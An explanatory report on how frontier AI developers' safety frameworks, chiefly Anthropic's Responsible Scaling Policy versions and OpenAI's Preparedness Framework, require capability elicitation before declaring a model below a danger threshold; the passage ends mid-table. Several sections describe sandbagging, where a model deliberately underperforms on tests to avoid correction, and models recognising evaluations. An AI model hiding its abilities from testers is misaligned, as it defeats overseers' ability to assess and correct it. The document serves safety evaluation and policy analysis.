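# What frontier AI developers' safety frameworks require of capability elicitation

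## Why a finding of "below the threshold" depends on how hard the testers tried

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The commitments were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

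Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do AI research with little human involvement. For each area, the developer usually describes one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do and Google DeepMind by the additional harm it expects to follow, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

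The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as built on "if-then commitments". If a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use such weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts the model's deployment and monitors its use in real time. Tightening security mainly means protecting the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Some frameworks add a higher level at which development stops until adequate safeguards exist. If the tests put the model below the threshold, the developer may go ahead with only its ordinary protections.

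A below-threshold finding therefore in effect allows a company to go ahead with its model, and the company that wants this finding usually runs the tests. Anterola and colleagues note that developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Elicitation and its techniques

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance on a task. It matters because a finished model's score on hacking or biology tasks varies with the instructions, software and time it gets. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Under-elicitation is the error of reporting less capability than the model has. Seven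 of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain a clause on the subject.

The most basic technique removes refusals. Developers train their released models to decline dangerous requests, so a tester who makes such a request may learn little about what the model knows. Many testers therefore use a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without safety refusals. One way to produce it is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning can also make the model better at the tested task, for example by training it on worked solutions to hacking exercises. This imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

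Other techniques change how the model is used without changing its weights. Testers can give the model tools, such as a command line, a program that runs its code or a web browser. A scaffold is software that lets the model plan, call those tools, keep notes and continue over many steps, sometimes with several copies of the model criticising one another's work. More inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, lets it reason for longer before giving a final answer. Expert prompting uses a specialist who knows how to break the problem into parts and can tell when an answer is wrong.

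In best-of-*n* sampling, the simplest method, the tester draws *n* answers and keeps the best. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries, and about 88 percent in twenty. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether he can recognise the good answer. A hacker knows at once when he has got into a server, but a novice with twenty different laboratory protocols may not know which one works.

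### What a success shows and what a failure shows

Suppose a tester asks a model, in an ordinary chat window, to break into a practice server. The model proposes some commands, but it cannot run them or read the error messages, and its plan fails at the second step. The tester then connects the same model to a terminal, where it runs a command, reads the error, corrects itself and breaks in after forty minutes. The first test therefore showed only that the model did not break into the server in one attempt from a chat window, not that it was unable to.

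A single successful set-up is enough to show that a model can do a task, but to show that it cannot, a tester would have to know that every set-up fails, and nobody can try them all. A test reports the best score among the set-ups the testers tried, while the score that matters for safety is the best among all the set-ups an attacker has the resources to use. As long as the attacker could also use everything the testers tried, the reported score can equal or fall short of the attacker's best score, but cannot exceed it. A finding that a model "cannot" do a task therefore means only that the testers could not get it to do the task with the effort they made. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, likewise concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

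A model's score can depend heavily on how hard the testers try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A finding of "below the threshold" based on the first figure would have reflected the limits of the original scaffold rather than those of the model.

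A success needs some checking too. The model may have seen the solution during training or guessed it, or the scoring script may contain a bug. A success on a simplified exercise also doesn't prove that the model could do the same to a defended company network. But a tester can settle most of these doubts by reading the record of the run, whereas the doubt about a failure is whether the model would succeed in a run that nobody has tried.

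Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't correct for a bad scaffold, which will produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. Small samples prove very little, because a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) tells developers who need 95 percent confidence to keep running tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or else to treat the model as above it.

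Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. They allow one exception in principle. When the danger is misuse by people, a developer only needs to know what the relevant people could get out of the model, and testers who are better at elicitation than the attackers can answer that question. Testers may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model, which can push the test result above anything an attacker would reach. That advantage disappears if the weights leak. Outperforming attackers also gives no assurance about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had discovered.

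*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats how strongly elicitation bounds risk as a messy empirical question. This position seems more workable for a framework because it allows a limited claim that testers can support with evidence, such as "this model cannot help a small criminal group with a month to spare," instead of the blanket claim that "this model is incapable."

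### Three causes of a misleadingly low score

A low score may be accurate. When it understates what the model can do, the cause is usually refusal, weak tooling or prompting, or deliberate underperformance by the model, and each calls for a different remedy.

METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) class some failures as "spurious", meaning that they reveal nothing about the model's underlying ability and that a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Ethical refusals are the easiest to spot, because they are explicit in the model's answer. The guidelines also include less obvious behaviour, such as claiming to be unable to use the internet when the model has a browser, or doing part of a task and suggesting that somebody else finish the rest. It is a mistake to count such runs as evidence of inability.

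Weak tooling and prompting are harder to see, since the model appears to try and fail. METR gives the examples of agent code that accidentally cuts off the end of the task instructions, and of a model that submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused, which a reminder in the scaffold would fix. The remedy is to read the transcripts of failed runs, fix whatever is easy to fix and run the task again. The remaining failures should be ones with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested experimentally whether the kinds of failure are as distinct as its scheme assumes.

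Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model that has an ability but holds it back because it is being tested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) suggests that ordinary training might produce sandbagging if a model learns that showing dangerous abilities leads to correction. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, still called sandbagging hypothetical. Researchers have since demonstrated more of what sandbagging requires. According to O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and some reason about how to respond strategically. Earlier work reviewed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) showed that a plain instruction can make models underperform specifically on dangerous-capability tests.

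Better prompts do little to counter a model that is deliberately underperforming, so testers fine-tune it on the task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* argues that a scheming model could resist this training only after a sudden jump in capability, which developers might notice by tracking improvement across successive models. However, Barnett and Thiergart observe that there are no worked solutions to train on for an attack that no human has thought of. Redwood Research worries that the model may need more examples than the testers have, or may do the task better with a non-human approach than by imitating people.

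To test how well fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them, and few natural cases have been found. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then measuring how much of the skill each fine-tuning method recovers without it. The paper also raises the possibility that a developer might hide a model's abilities, and compares this to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. METR's guidelines give this possibility as one reason for outside evaluators to do their own active elicitation, since a model tweaked to fail particular tasks will often keep most of the relevant ability.

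### What a framework has to fix before the finding means anything

If a finding that a model "cannot" do something always means that it cannot under the conditions tested, a framework that doesn't specify those conditions lets the developer choose them after seeing the results. At least four conditions need to be set in advance.

The finding depends partly on which version of the model is tested. The version on sale refuses dangerous requests, so testing it measures the model and its safeguards together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that tests meant to set an upper bound on risk should use models without mitigations that suppress their capabilities, because anyone who obtains the weights can easily remove the safeguards. Where several fine-tuned versions exist, METR recommends that testers report the one that scores highest.

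A framework also needs to specify the tools and the budget. METR's minimum is written-out reasoning, a command line whose output the model can read, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model's working memory. Under its companion protocol, the compute allowed for a task should cost at least twice what a human would charge to do it. If a framework requires only "appropriate" tools, whoever runs the test decides which tools to use.

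The finding also depends on whose resources the test is meant to imitate. The Google DeepMind paper defines elicitation by the effort "a motivated bad actor would carry out", but UK AISI distinguishes bad actors by their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the compute they can pay for. A developer's staff can probably outdo an amateur on all three, but they may not outdo a state. Barnett and Thiergart add that the capabilities of states are classified, so a developer cannot be sure what it would have to match. A finding of "below the threshold" may therefore hold for amateurs but not for states, and if the framework doesn't specify which actor it means, readers can't tell what the finding covers.

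The last condition is time. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that also uses password-protected models, notes that people have sometimes drawn latent capabilities out of models long after their release. METR (2024), in a report on post-training enhancements, therefore advises a safety margin to cover improvements that the developer makes before its next round of tests, or that outsiders make with stolen weights. The margin needed depends on the decision that the finding supports. METR's protocol distinguishes between holding the weights, using the model internally, deploying it and training a more powerful successor, and calls for a score adjustment suited to each. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it when a better scaffold appears, and add safeguards then. It cannot recall published weights, so a finding that supports an open release must also hold for elicitation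 techniques invented later.

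## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, most of which did not change the elicitation requirement. Version 1.0 based this requirement on two numbers, version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced the numbers with a general standard, and version 3.0 (February 2026) removed the standard.

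The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. Under the early versions, a model found to be below the threshold could stay at ASL-2.

### The 1 percent rule

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined an ASL-3 model by what it could do "immediately" or after further work costing less than 1 percent of "the total training cost". That work would use the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering. The model counted as ASL-3 if, in either case, it could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or pass half of a set of tests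 for early signs of self-replication.

The 1 percent was therefore part of the definition of a dangerous model, not an amount of compute that testers had to use, although the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarised it as "using 1% of compute for elicitation".

If cost is proportional to computation, one percent of a training run of 10^26 operations is 10^24 operations. A model trained with that run was ASL-3 if a thief could turn it into a useful guide to building a biological weapon with 5 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning, even if the version on sale refused every such request. If the same result took 10^25 operations, a tenth of the original run, the model was not ASL-3 by this rule. A tester who spent 10^22 operations without success had used only a hundredth of the one-percent allowance, and needed some argument about what the rest could achieve.

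Because the rule referred to cost, it also covered work that uses hardly any computation, such as an expert's time. For example, the allowance for a run costing $100 million would be $1 million. This was an odd way to model an attacker, because the allowance grew with Anthropic's own spending, which doesn't affect how much money a terrorist group has.

The rule treated refusals as "likely irrelevant" to the classification, because Anthropic reasoned that anyone could almost certainly fine-tune them away for less than 1 percent of the training cost. The definition also covered every stage of training, including the model before Anthropic had trained it to refuse. The tests had to use something "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques". Anthropic admitted in the same passage that nobody could yet establish a true upper bound on what such a model can do, a point that Barnett and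 Thiergart argued at length the following year.

### The sixfold buffer

The second number was the safety margin between the level at which a test would give a warning and the level that would be dangerous. Anthropic measured this margin in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as the extra computation that would have brought the same improvement. It aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. It committed to running them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

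Suppose a model reaches the alarm level at 10^26 effective operations and becomes dangerous at 6 × 10^26. It passes a test just below 10^26. The next test, just below 4 × 10^26, sets off the alarm while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. This works because the sixfold buffer is larger than the fourfold testing interval, and the remaining margin lets training continue while the testers finish.

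Under-elicitation uses up that margin. Let *u* be the factor of effective compute by which testers underrate a model. The alarm then goes off only when the model's true level is *u* times the alarm level, or up to 4*u* times if the timing is bad. The model is still below the dangerous level only if 4*u* is less than 6, so *u* must be below 1.5. The five- to twentyfold gain from elicitation in UK AISI's guide is well above that. Anthropic had promised techniques close to its best, so its error should have been much smaller, but the buffer left little room for testers to miss a useful technique.

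Anthropic expected that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to allow for new elicitation techniques. If it found that it had under-elicited a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It thought the buffer would make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

No test reports its result in effective compute, so Anthropic had to express the buffer as a pass mark. An appendix on autonomous abilities listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, including setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys and writing a worm that spreads to almost undefended machines. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought that developers could easily improve on a 10 percent success rate. A model that passed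 half of the tasks reached the warning threshold. Anthropic chose the 50 percent mark to provide the buffer, but the appendix contains no calculation that connects 50 percent with a factor of six. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would also quite often fail all ten tries.

The same appendix gave testers detailed instructions:

- train the model in general computer use, on tasks similar to the test tasks but not identical to them;
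- train it to be as helpful as possible, so that it does not refuse;
- allow about $1,000 of inference per attempt, roughly the cost of an expert working for eight hours, and more if known improvements in elicitation are still missing from the set-up;
- have a person read the transcripts and summarise why the model failed, in order to catch failures caused by the set-up.

At ten attempts on each of five tasks, the ceiling is about $50,000 for the whole set. METR's 2024 protocol set a more generous budget of at least twice the human cost. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them, but neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 is as concrete about how to elicit capabilities.

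### Why Anthropic dropped the numbers

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contains neither number. The change log that Anthropic reprints in later versions lists two general requirements that replaced the numbers. Testers were to match the efforts Anthropic expected of potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods may go out of date as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs.

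The second reason is convincing because Anthropic had tried. Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page an October 2024 review of how well it had followed version 1.0. In that review, the company admits that the tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed" to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because no available technique could predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

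The first reason doesn't apply well to the 1 percent rule. That rule set a share of training cost and covered whichever techniques were best at the time, so it would have included new techniques automatically. A better argument for the change is that an attacker's resources don't depend on how much Anthropic spends on training, a problem that "match the adversary" addresses.

The new wording dropped a standard that readers could check. In the October 2024 review, Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as best-of-*n* sampling and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to write out its reasoning). It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said that it now kept track of such gaps. This was plainly a shortfall under version 1.0, which called for techniques close to the best available. Version 2.0 mentions neither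 technique, so it would be much harder to show that the same omission violated it. Similarly, Anthropic could report that it had missed the sixfold figure for the buffer only because the policy had specified a number.

Anthropic's third admission was that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its staff improve their elicitation, and it found that the short interval generally made teams test often when more thorough testing would have been better. Version 2.0 doubled the interval to six months. Both rushed and late tests can miss a capability, but Anthropic's experience counts in favour of the longer interval.

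### What the version 2.2 clause required

Version 2.2, which was in force from May 2025 until February 2026, kept version 2.0's elicitation clause word for word. Anthropic had to show that any model due for full testing was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group, without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

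The showing required Anthropic to identify the most likely and most consequential threats, run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, meet the elicitation clause, and forecast informally whether more training or elicitation would raise the scores before the next round. The elicitation clause has four sentences, and some of its verbs are stronger than others.

| Subject | Operative words | Force |
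|---|---|---|
| The result to show | researchers "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results" | Duty |
| Resources for the researchers | "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" | Duty, with no amount |
| The version of the model | test "without safety mechanisms", such as training to refuse | "Should" |
| Scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting | "consider the possible performance increase" | Duty to consider |
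| Minimum preparation | "basic finetuning" for instruction following, tool use and few refusals | Duty |

The main requirement put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Testers had to show that capable researchers could not elicit a dangerous ability, not just that they had found none themselves. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to treat the model as having passed the threshold, apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and test again to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. It did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This default gives the developer a reason to elicit well, because weak evidence leads to more safeguards, but it only helps if whoever judges the evidence can tell that it is weak.

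"Extrapolate" is a weaker requirement than "match", because researchers did not need a year and an attacker's whole budget. They could, for example, run the model with one, ten and a hundred attempts, see how the score rose and extend the curve. This method depends on the curve staying smooth, and the clause didn't specify how to extrapolate or how much margin to leave. In a footnote, Anthropic promised some headroom in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning service, or stole it and improved it in the following months, but conceded that such effects were very hard to estimate.

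The threshold definitions partly described the realistic attacker, whom the clause also left undefined. The lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned attackers with a basic scientific background, funding, up to a year of time and no specialised expertise. It was based on how much more they could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. The higher threshold concerned moderately resourced state programmes, and Anthropic made it more precise by asking whether a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could approach the abilities of a world-class state weapons team. If researchers can't get the model to give novices useful help, that is little evidence about whether it could help such a team.

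The attacker standard hardly works for automated AI research, because the danger may come from the model's work inside Anthropic with no attacker involved. The relevant capability is the most that anyone at the company can get the model to do, or that it can do by itself. Version 2.2 dealt with this by testing for something easier. If a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic considered that sufficient to rule out both of its AI research thresholds. This left a kind of safety buffer, though of unspecified size, because the test was set well below the thresholds.

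The clause did not cover cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed them as a capability under investigation, set no threshold for them, and allowed Anthropic to test for them before or after release.

The clause uses its weakest verb, "consider", for most of the techniques that matter. "Consider" could mean building a good scaffold and running the tests again, or writing a paragraph about how much a good scaffold might add. The first sentence of the clause supports the stricter reading, because researchers who had not tried the obvious techniques could hardly demonstrate that an attacker would fail. On the looser reading, the only technique Anthropic had to apply was basic fine-tuning, which doesn't include training on the dangerous task itself. The clause also left out best-of-*n* sampling and inference compute, although Anthropic had named best-of-*n* among its own omissions on the day the clause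 took effect.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy. Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback mainly to improve its later methods, but said it would "likely" consult them before deciding a high-stakes case.

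### When a full retest was due

The clause applied only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, or if six months had passed, during which better fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds would have accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full test at any time.

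A model trained with twice the computation, using methods twice as efficient, counts as a fourfold increase and triggers the full test, whereas tripling the computation with unchanged methods does not. Small increases add up because each new model is compared with the last fully tested one. If each model is a 1.5-fold increase over the one before, the third is about 3.4 times the baseline and does not trigger the full test, but the fourth, at about 5.1 times, does.

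Anthropic set the second condition in calendar time because it had no way to measure the gains from better elicitation. A footnote in an appendix to version 2.2 roughly estimates average progress between 2018 and 2024. By that estimate, training compute grew about 4.2 times a year and algorithms became about 2.8 times more efficient, a combined increase of roughly twelvefold a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes a little under seven months, so the two conditions would be met at about the same time. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training added another factor of three a year, or about 1.7 in six months.

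Six months was a modest gap between tests if progress was steady, but the schedule could miss a sudden advance. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so its tracking might not detect a scaffold that greatly improved a model's hacking or research ability. If such a scaffold appeared two months after the last test, it would go untested for another four months unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened.

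### The 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) gives competition as the reason for the rewrite. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. This explains why Anthropic might no longer promise certain safeguards unconditionally, but not why it would stop promising to test its own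 models in a certain way, since a developer can find out what its model can do regardless of what its rivals build.

A more relevant reason appears in the section on thresholds, where Anthropic says that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But the old clause set only a standard of proof and a short list of preparations, and left the choice of tests open, so it was not highly specific.

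Version 3.4 has no elicitation clause. The word "elicitation" appears once, in the change log's explanation of the October 2024 changes. The entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 cover thresholds, internal feedback, outside review, redactions and the scope of reports, but record no change to testing methods, so Anthropic evidently removed the clause in the February rewrite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists policy changes that match those made up to version 3.4, which suggests that this version was still in force then.

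The nearest replacement is a promise to put "significant effort into investigating (for example, via capability evaluations) the case for risk". Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to prove that a capability was absent. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as over the threshold and strengthen safeguards. That rule has been removed, and Anthropic now has to look for evidence of risk, with capability evaluations given only as an example of how it might do so. If it finds little evidence, there may be little risk or the search may have been poor, and the policy has no rule for telling which.

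This matters more for some thresholds than for others. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for existing chemical and biological weapons in any case, so finding that a new model falls below that threshold would change little. The finding matters more for novel weapons, because crossing that threshold would extend protections of the same strength to more kinds of use. For novel weapons, version 3.4 also describes the attacker better than version 2.2 did, giving the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international universities, but the policy does not require testers to imitate that team.

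A developer may also argue that its model is safe because it could not carry out serious sabotage without anyone noticing. Version 3.4 recommends that developers support this argument with capability assessments showing that the model lacks the ability. This kind of below-threshold finding depends most on elicitation, because the model might be hiding what it can do. However, this recommendation is one of those for the industry as a whole, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

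The threshold for automated research relies less on elicitation. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly involve automation. Anthropic can observe the second condition directly, although the acceleration may already be under way by then.

### Published reasoning and outside review

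When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) promised new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main one is the Risk Report, which it will publish every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. It must describe the threats considered, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. This criterion serves the same purpose as the old fourfold trigger but sets no numerical threshold.

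This is an improvement in one respect, because readers outside the company can spot weak elicitation in a published argument, whereas under version 2.2 Anthropic promised the public only summaries of its capability reports. Anthropic must also share the full text with at least 200 employees and ask its staff to identify weaknesses in the method. However, the required contents do not include how testers elicited the results, so a report could give a score but omit the scaffold and the number of attempts behind it without breaking the policy.

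Outside review could fill that gap. Reviewers must have experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities, know how such evaluations can mislead, and have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with only the redactions required by law, and comment publicly on whether it contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They could ask, for example, why the testers made ten attempts and not a hundred.

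Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular outside review. The policy requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second condition is partly circular because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If poor elicitation makes a model appear to fall below it, the policy does not require the review that might have caught the mistake. The Trust's power to ask for a review, which Anthropic added in version 3.2, is a better safeguard because it does not depend on a test result.

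Anthropic also hires an outside party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's procedures, as it did under version 2.2. Under the old clause, the reviewer could check whether Anthropic had tested a model without its refusals and done the basic fine-tuning. Version 3.4 has no such yes-or-no requirements. Anthropic may still do everything the old clause required, but the policy no longer requires it to. Anthropic says it handles regulatory requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents.

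Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the new form. Its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which depends on elicitation because it is a claim about what the models cannot do. Most of the others concern other matters, such as whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the damage. If testers have underestimated the models' capabilities, the first claim weakens but the others may still hold. Under version 2.2, by contrast, whether a model could stay at ASL-2 depended entirely on a below-threshold finding.

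Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. This disclosure helps readers judge the finding, but it does not commit Anthropic to any particular level of elicitation effort for the next report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to maintain the safeguards described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes. It has no equivalent rule for testing methods, so Anthropic could elicit capabilities less thoroughly next time without having to disclose the change.

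## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test models that it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 calls for such fine-tuning only where the expected attacker could also do it, for instance because OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights.

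### The "worst known case" of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

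For the rating without safeguards, OpenAI wanted to test a "worst known case", meaning a model tailored to the domain. It would run its evaluations on base models with strong prompts and also on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". A misuse vector is a route by which someone could use the model to do harm, such as writing software exploits. The beta therefore required fine-tuning for each kind of misuse, without the "wherever appropriate" condition that OpenAI put on tailoring the prompts.

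OpenAI promised to test specialised versions of its models for each risk category because fine-tuning and other specialised enhancements may bring out more of a model's ability in a particular category. Training on hacking exercises, for example, may make a model much better at hacking but no better at biology, so testing one all-purpose version would understate some of the risks. Because there were four categories, the promise implied at least four specialised versions of every model tested.

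OpenAI did not specify how much data, computation or staff time to use for any of them. A template for publishing the ratings called for the "best known capability elicitation techniques", so the standard depended on what OpenAI knew. If OpenAI knew that a longer training run would raise the score, a short one fell below the standard. Outsiders had no figure to check, whereas Anthropic's policy of the same year at least included a figure of 1 percent.

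The beta framework was more exact about when to test. OpenAI planned to run tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. A sixteenfold increase in effective compute would therefore require about four rounds of tests, compared with two under Anthropic's fourfold interval.

In one of the beta's two example scenarios, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, discovers a much more effective prompting technique. Based on this discovery, the team projects that a model will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at high or below. Acting on a forecast partly serves the purpose of a safety buffer, provided that the forecast accounts for improvements in elicitation techniques.

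### The adversary in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Under the framework's elicitation clause, OpenAI's tests are "intended to approximate the full capability" that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model it plans to release. OpenAI aims for the high end of the elicitation it expects from people trying to misuse the model. The standard is now the best an attacker could do rather than the best OpenAI knows how to do, a change similar to one Anthropic made six months earlier. The threat model therefore determines how much capability testers must try to elicit, and they have less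 to elicit if they assume a weak attacker.

The published thresholds describe these attackers only in general terms. In biology, the High threshold concerns novices with a basic technical background, and the Critical threshold partly concerns experts developing a dangerous new agent. The High threshold for cybersecurity describes what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, without naming an attacker. For AI self-improvement, as for Anthropic's research thresholds, there may be no attacker to approximate. A model reaches the High threshold in this category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

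OpenAI then lists three measures that apply whatever access the attacker has. One is that testers use the "highest-capability tier" of the system's settings. For example, if a model can reason briefly or at length, they test it at length. This covers some of the benefit of inference compute, but the clause does not mention repeated sampling, so it does not clearly cover drawing a hundred answers and keeping the best.

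Testers also use a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety refusals on the tests themselves. This is easier to check than an instruction to use a helpful-only model, because it concerns the outcome. If a model refuses 30 of 200 questions and would have answered 18 of those correctly, refusals lower its score by nine percentage points, and anyone who counts them can see that the result is unreliable. OpenAI gives no figure for "negligible", and counting refusals will not detect deliberately poor answers.

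Finally, testers use the "best presently-available scaffolds". Anthropic's version 2.2 required testers only to consider how much scaffolding might add. A tester who kept using GPT-4 Turbo's old scaffold after the far better Naptime became available would clearly have failed to meet OpenAI's requirement. It is less clear whether "available" includes software that a criminal group or a state has built for itself.

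All this describes what OpenAI's tests are meant to do, which is a weaker commitment than the beta's "we will be running them". OpenAI summarises the clause in its list of changes as a promise to "consider a range of techniques". If testers left out a useful technique, an outsider who found out could say that they had approximated the adversary badly, but would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken a rule.

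### Why fine-tuning depends on access

OpenAI writes that testers should tailor their measures to the "level of expected access", and gives the example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. The list of changes describes the new clause as "more detail" on elicitation, but does not mention that OpenAI removed its promise to fine-tune for every misuse vector.

Version 2 still allows for fine-tuning that removes refusals, since OpenAI notes that this "may require a separate model variant". But fine-tuning that makes the model better at the dangerous task is now conditional.

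| Who has the model | What they can do with it | What version 2 provides |
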